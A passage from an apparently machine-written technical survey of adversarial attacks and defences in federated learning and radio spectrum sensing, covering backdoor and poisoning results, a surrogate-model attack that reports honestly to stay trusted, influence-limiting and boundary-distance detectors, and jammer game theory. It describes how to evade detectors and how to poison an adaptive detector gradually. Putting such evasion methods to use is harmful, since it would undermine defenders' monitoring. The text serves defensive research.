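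Li and colleagues proved that the version with the exact gradient comes within $\varepsilon$ of a first-order equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. At such a point, neither side gains much from a small change, but a large change might still help. The proof also applies only when whatever helps one side hurts the other. This holds for an attacker that wants to lower accuracy, but a backdoor can work perfectly without affecting accuracy on ordinary images.

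After deployment, the server adapts its policy for a limited number of rounds, for example 50 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. It does not have the clients' data, so it cannot measure its true reward and instead estimates it from generated data. If an attacker behaved honestly during these rounds, the server would have no attack to adapt to.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, 100 clients and a version of the defence trained only on attacks that do not respond to the defender. Each cell gives the shared model's average accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate:

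| Attack | Plain averaging | Two existing defences combined | Meta-learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8%, 10.0% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 70.5%, 10.0% |
| IPM (lowers accuracy) | 13.7%, 3.1% | 66.6%, 9.7% | 68.6%, 6.4% |
| DBA (backdoor) | 70.1%, 78.2% | 66.2%, 99.5% | 67.0%, 28.4% |
| IPM and a second backdoor attack, BFL | 31.0%, 82.2% | 68.2%, 2.7% | 69.5%, 0.3% |
| LMP (lowers accuracy) and DBA | 11.2%, 18.2% | 60.3%, 84.2% | 69.3%, 21.4% |

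The combined defence pairs FLTrust, which uses the server's trusted data to judge updates, with NeuroClip, which limits neuron activations after training. The meta-learned defence did much better against DBA, a backdoor attack that splits its trigger among several clients. But its training set included IPM, LMP, BFL and DBA, so the mixtures are only new combinations of attacks from that set.

Two other results give more evidence about transfer. One version trained only on attackers that learn, and never on LMP, which is a fixed attack. After adapting, it resisted LMP almost as well as a version that had trained on LMP. The attack may not have been entirely new to it, though, because the learning attackers tune combinations of existing attacks. Another version, trained only on fixed attacks, adapted slowly to a learning attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10.

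Backdoors were harder to defend against when the server did not know the trigger. When it knew only the attacker's target label, the backdoor still succeeded nearly half of the time at the end of training. Reconstructing the trigger from the clients' updates during deployment reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%.

Li and colleagues also bound how much a fixed policy's average reward can change when it faces an attack outside the training set. This bound could supply the extra assumption that a min-max guarantee needs for such attacks. It depends on how much the distribution of whole training runs under the new attack differs from that under the training attacks. Over hundreds of rounds, however, even slightly different attacks produce runs that are easy to tell apart, so the distance between the distributions approaches its maximum and the bound allows almost any difference in reward.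 The evidence for transfer is therefore experimental, and a radio version would also depend on how realistically the server can simulate channels and signals.

### An attacker that imitates the fusion centre

Sensors can also pool their measurements without training a shared model. In cooperative spectrum sensing, each sensor reports the energy it measures on a channel, and a fusion centre decides from all the reports whether the channel is free. Compromised sensors can send false reports. Defences flag reports that are outliers or do not fit a learned pattern, and sensors whose reports often disagree with the final decision.

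*When Attackers Meet AI* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that avoids such signs. It is called Learning-Evaluation-Beating, after its three stages. The attacker controls some of the sensors and sees the fusion centre's decisions, which the centre has to announce. In the first stage, the attacker trains six surrogate models to predict these decisions from its own sensors' measurements. In the second, it checks how often each surrogate has been right and attacks only if the best one has reached 85%. In the third, it searches for the smallest change to its reports that flips the surrogate's decision. When it doesn't attack, it reports honestly so that its sensors stay trusted.

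The team tested the attack against eight existing defences, using television signals recorded over 100 hours by 20 inexpensive receivers in and around a campus building. With eight compromised sensors, the surrogates stabilised after about 500 time slots, a little over four hours. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 82%, but the detailed results range from 71% to 90% of attempts, depending on the defence. The fusion centre made wrong decisions in 45% to 80% of all slots. Three compromised sensors were enough to disrupt nearly 20% of slots.

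The attack works because honest measurements of signal strength vary widely with the weather, the time of day and the sensor's location. A defence therefore has to tolerate a wide range of reports, and the attacker stays within that range. A transmitter can make deliberate errors to mislead a learning jammer, but if the fusion centre did this to corrupt the attacker's surrogate models, it would also mislead the honest sensors that rely on its decisions.

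### Limiting what any group of sensors can do

Luo and colleagues' defence does not try to identify the attacker. It measures the influence $I(S)$ of a group of sensors $S$, meaning the share of cases in which the group could flip the decision by changing its own reports. If a group exceeds a limit, the fusion centre reduces its weight. For $n$ sensors, the limit is

$$\delta(S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c_1(|S|-n/2)}}-c_2\sum_{j\in S}d_j,$$

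where $|S|$ is the number of sensors in the group, and $d_j$ measures how much the distribution of sensor $j$'s readings has changed since training. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strictness. The defence involves neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg game.

The team combined it with an existing defence based on trust scores. The table shows the share of slots with a wrong decision:

| Compromised sensors | Trust scores only | With influence limits |
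|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 21% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 34% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 45% | 9.5% |

The limits prevent more than three quarters of the disruption, but quadruple the errors when nobody attacks. By the break-even formula given earlier, they do more good than harm if eight compromised sensors are active more than 1.7% of the time, or if two are active more than about 11% of the time. Without trust scores, the limits reduced disruption from 85% to 27%. Four other defences designed for spectrum sensing reduced it to between 31% and 38%.

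A limit on influence may transfer better than a model of the attacker because it restricts the damage however the attacker computes its reports. For example, suppose 20 sensors vote and a decision needs 11 votes. Eight compromised sensors can force a wrong decision only if at least three of the 12 honest ones also err. If each honest sensor errs independently 5% of the time, this happens in about 2% of slots, whatever surrogate or search method the attacker uses. This figure would not hold if the attacker could also mislead honest sensors, for instance by transmitting a false signal that they all receive.

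The published defence has this property only in part. With the recommended values, $c_1=0.05$ and $c_2=0.5$, the first term of the limit is a generous 0.39 for a single sensor and 0.475 for a group of eight. Much of the restriction can come from the second term, which penalises sensors whose readings have changed. If $d_j$ were 0.1 for each of the eight sensors, their limit would fall to 0.075. An attacker could avoid most of this penalty by keeping its readings close to their old distribution, while an honest sensor in a changed environment would still incur it. One of the paper's experiments reports the two constants the other way round, which would reduce the first term to 0.011 for a single sensor.

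Checking every group takes a lot of computation, since 20 sensors form more than a million groups. Luo and colleagues found little benefit in checking groups of more than four, but that still leaves 6,195 groups. *Low-cost Influence-Limiting Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) splits the sensors into two random halves and continues with whichever half exceeds its limit. It reduces weights only when both halves exceed their limits or no further split is possible. This took less than 20% of the original time, but disruption with eight compromised sensors rose from 9.5% to 10.5%. The search can miss attackers who are spread over both halves, because it stops if neither half exceeds its limit.

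### Watching the distance to the decision boundary

*Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticises influence limits for the computation they require and for making sensing less accurate. The objection about computation applies mainly to the original version. The objection about accuracy is fair, although the measured loss was only 0.6 percentage points.

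Their own method, which also involves no game, detects attacks but does not correct the decisions. An attacker that makes the smallest change needed to flip a decision leaves the combined report just across the classifier's decision boundary. Honest reports usually lie further from it. The fusion centre measures the distance from the boundary for each slot in a window and tests whether the distances follow the same distribution as in training. With a window of 25 slots and seven compromised sensors, the method detected about 97% of FGSM attacks, with false alarms below 1%. It detected at least 80% of attacks for all five attack methods tested, including PGD and DeepFool. All five look for small changes, so the results show transfer between related attacks.

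Infrequent attacks are much harder to detect:

| Share of slots attacked | 25-slot window | 100-slot window | 200-slot window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 48.5% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 27.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |

Even over a window of 200 slots (100 minutes), an attacker that strikes in one slot out of ten goes almost unnoticed. But it would corrupt only about 4% of all decisions, since FGSM flipped about 42% of the decisions it targeted.

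Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot imitate the normal distances because it would need to know the other sensors' readings and the classifier's parameters. Without that knowledge, the attacker cannot choose an exact distance, but it only needs the distribution of its distances over many slots to be close to the normal one. Sensors that observe the same channel have related readings, and Luo and colleagues' surrogates predicted the centre's decisions well without access to the other sensors' reports. An attacker could use a surrogate to aim further beyond the boundary, at the risk of looking like an outlier. Zhao and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

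### A learning jammer and a detector that adapts

*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) simulates a radio link in which both the attacker and the defender learn. "Zero-day" means the detector has never encountered the jamming strategy. Despite the word "co-evolving" in its title, the paper describes no alternating rounds of training. It also computes neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium.

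The transmitter has 64 channels and moves to another one when the receiver detects jamming. The jammer cannot see the detector's output, so it checks whether the transmitter's signal has left the channel. In each frame it chooses one of eight combinations of waveform and power, and its reward is

$$R=(1-\bar A)-\zeta g,$$

where $\bar A$ is the share of packets that the receiver acknowledges, $g$ is 1 if the jammer infers that the receiver has detected it and 0 otherwise, and $\zeta$ is the price of detection. It learns by trial and error which choice pays best in each situation. At SNRs of 15 dB and above, it disrupted more than 80% of the communication.

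The detector starts with classes for normal traffic and three known kinds of jammer. A neural network turns each frame into a point, and the detector compares that point with the centre of every known class. If the point is too far from all of them, the detector creates a new class. It acts only if two slightly altered copies of the frame give the same result. During operation, it keeps learning from unlabelled frames and replays labelled ones to avoid forgetting the known classes.

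The test used three jammers, each trained from a different starting point. The detector caught them 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 68% to 76% for an earlier method that labels unfamiliar signals as unknown. This is encouraging, but all three jammers use the same learning algorithm and eight actions. The published measures also leave out false alarms, which a more sensitive detector might raise more often.

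Learning during operation gives attackers another way to poison the detector. Each time the detector accepts a frame as normal, the centre of the normal class moves towards that frame. A jammer that increased its power slowly might shift the centre until strong jamming looked normal. Replaying labelled frames should limit this shift, but the study did not test it.

### Alternating training compared with commitment

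If the jammer and detector trained in turns, each would learn a good response to the other's latest version. In a Stackelberg solution, the defender instead judges every option by how it performs after the attacker has responded to it.

The vehicle game of Sagduyu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence, $r_D$ its success rate with it, and $\Delta=r_A-r_D$. If attacking costs $c_A$ and defending costs $c_D$, the payoffs, with the defender's first, are:

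| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | $-r_D-c_D,\ \ r_D-c_A$ | $-c_D,\ \ 0$ |
| No defence | $-r_A,\ \ r_A-c_A$ | $0,\ \ 0$ |

If $r_D<c_A<r_A$ and $c_D<\Delta$, an attacker and defender who take turns never settle, as in the earlier example of a transmitter and an attacker. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability $c_D/\Delta$ and the defender defends with probability $(r_A-c_A)/\Delta$.

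Sagduyu and colleagues did not solve a Stackelberg version, but its solution follows directly. A defender that commits to defending with slightly more than its Nash probability deters the attack, so its only loss comes from defending. Its payoff rises from $-c_Dr_A/\Delta$ to almost $-c_D(r_A-c_A)/\Delta$, a gain of nearly $c_Ac_D/\Delta$. With the illustrative values $r_A=0.8$, $r_D=0.1$, $c_A=0.3$ and $c_D=0.14$, the defender's average payoff is −0.295 if play cycles evenly through the four cells, −0.16 in the Nash equilibrium and about −0.10 with commitment.

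Gradient play can cycle even when the steps are small. Suppose the defender chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ while the attacker chooses $y$ to maximise it, both between −1 and 1. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, they circle the equilibrium at $(0,0)$, and each round multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ until $x$ or $y$ reaches ±1. A defender that moves first knows that the attacker's best response will make $xy$ equal to $|x|$, so it chooses $x=0$ at once.

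Alternating training can also overfit the detector to one jammer, for example to the waveform it uses most, and the detector may forget what it learned when it is trained against the next. Keeping earlier jammers in the training set reduces forgetting, but does not prepare the detector for a jammer that responds in a new way. Meta-Stackelberg learning addresses this more directly, because attackers of many types respond to each version of the defence in its inner loop before the defence changes. It still prepares the defender only for responses that the simulated attackers can find.

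Experimenters could measure how much a detector's performance depends on its training opponent by freezing the detector and training new jammers against it. These should include jammers with other learning algorithms, waveforms and goals. Testing the frozen detector on all its earlier opponents would show what it had forgotten. A second test with adaptation switched back on would show whether a jammer can gradually corrupt what the detector learns.
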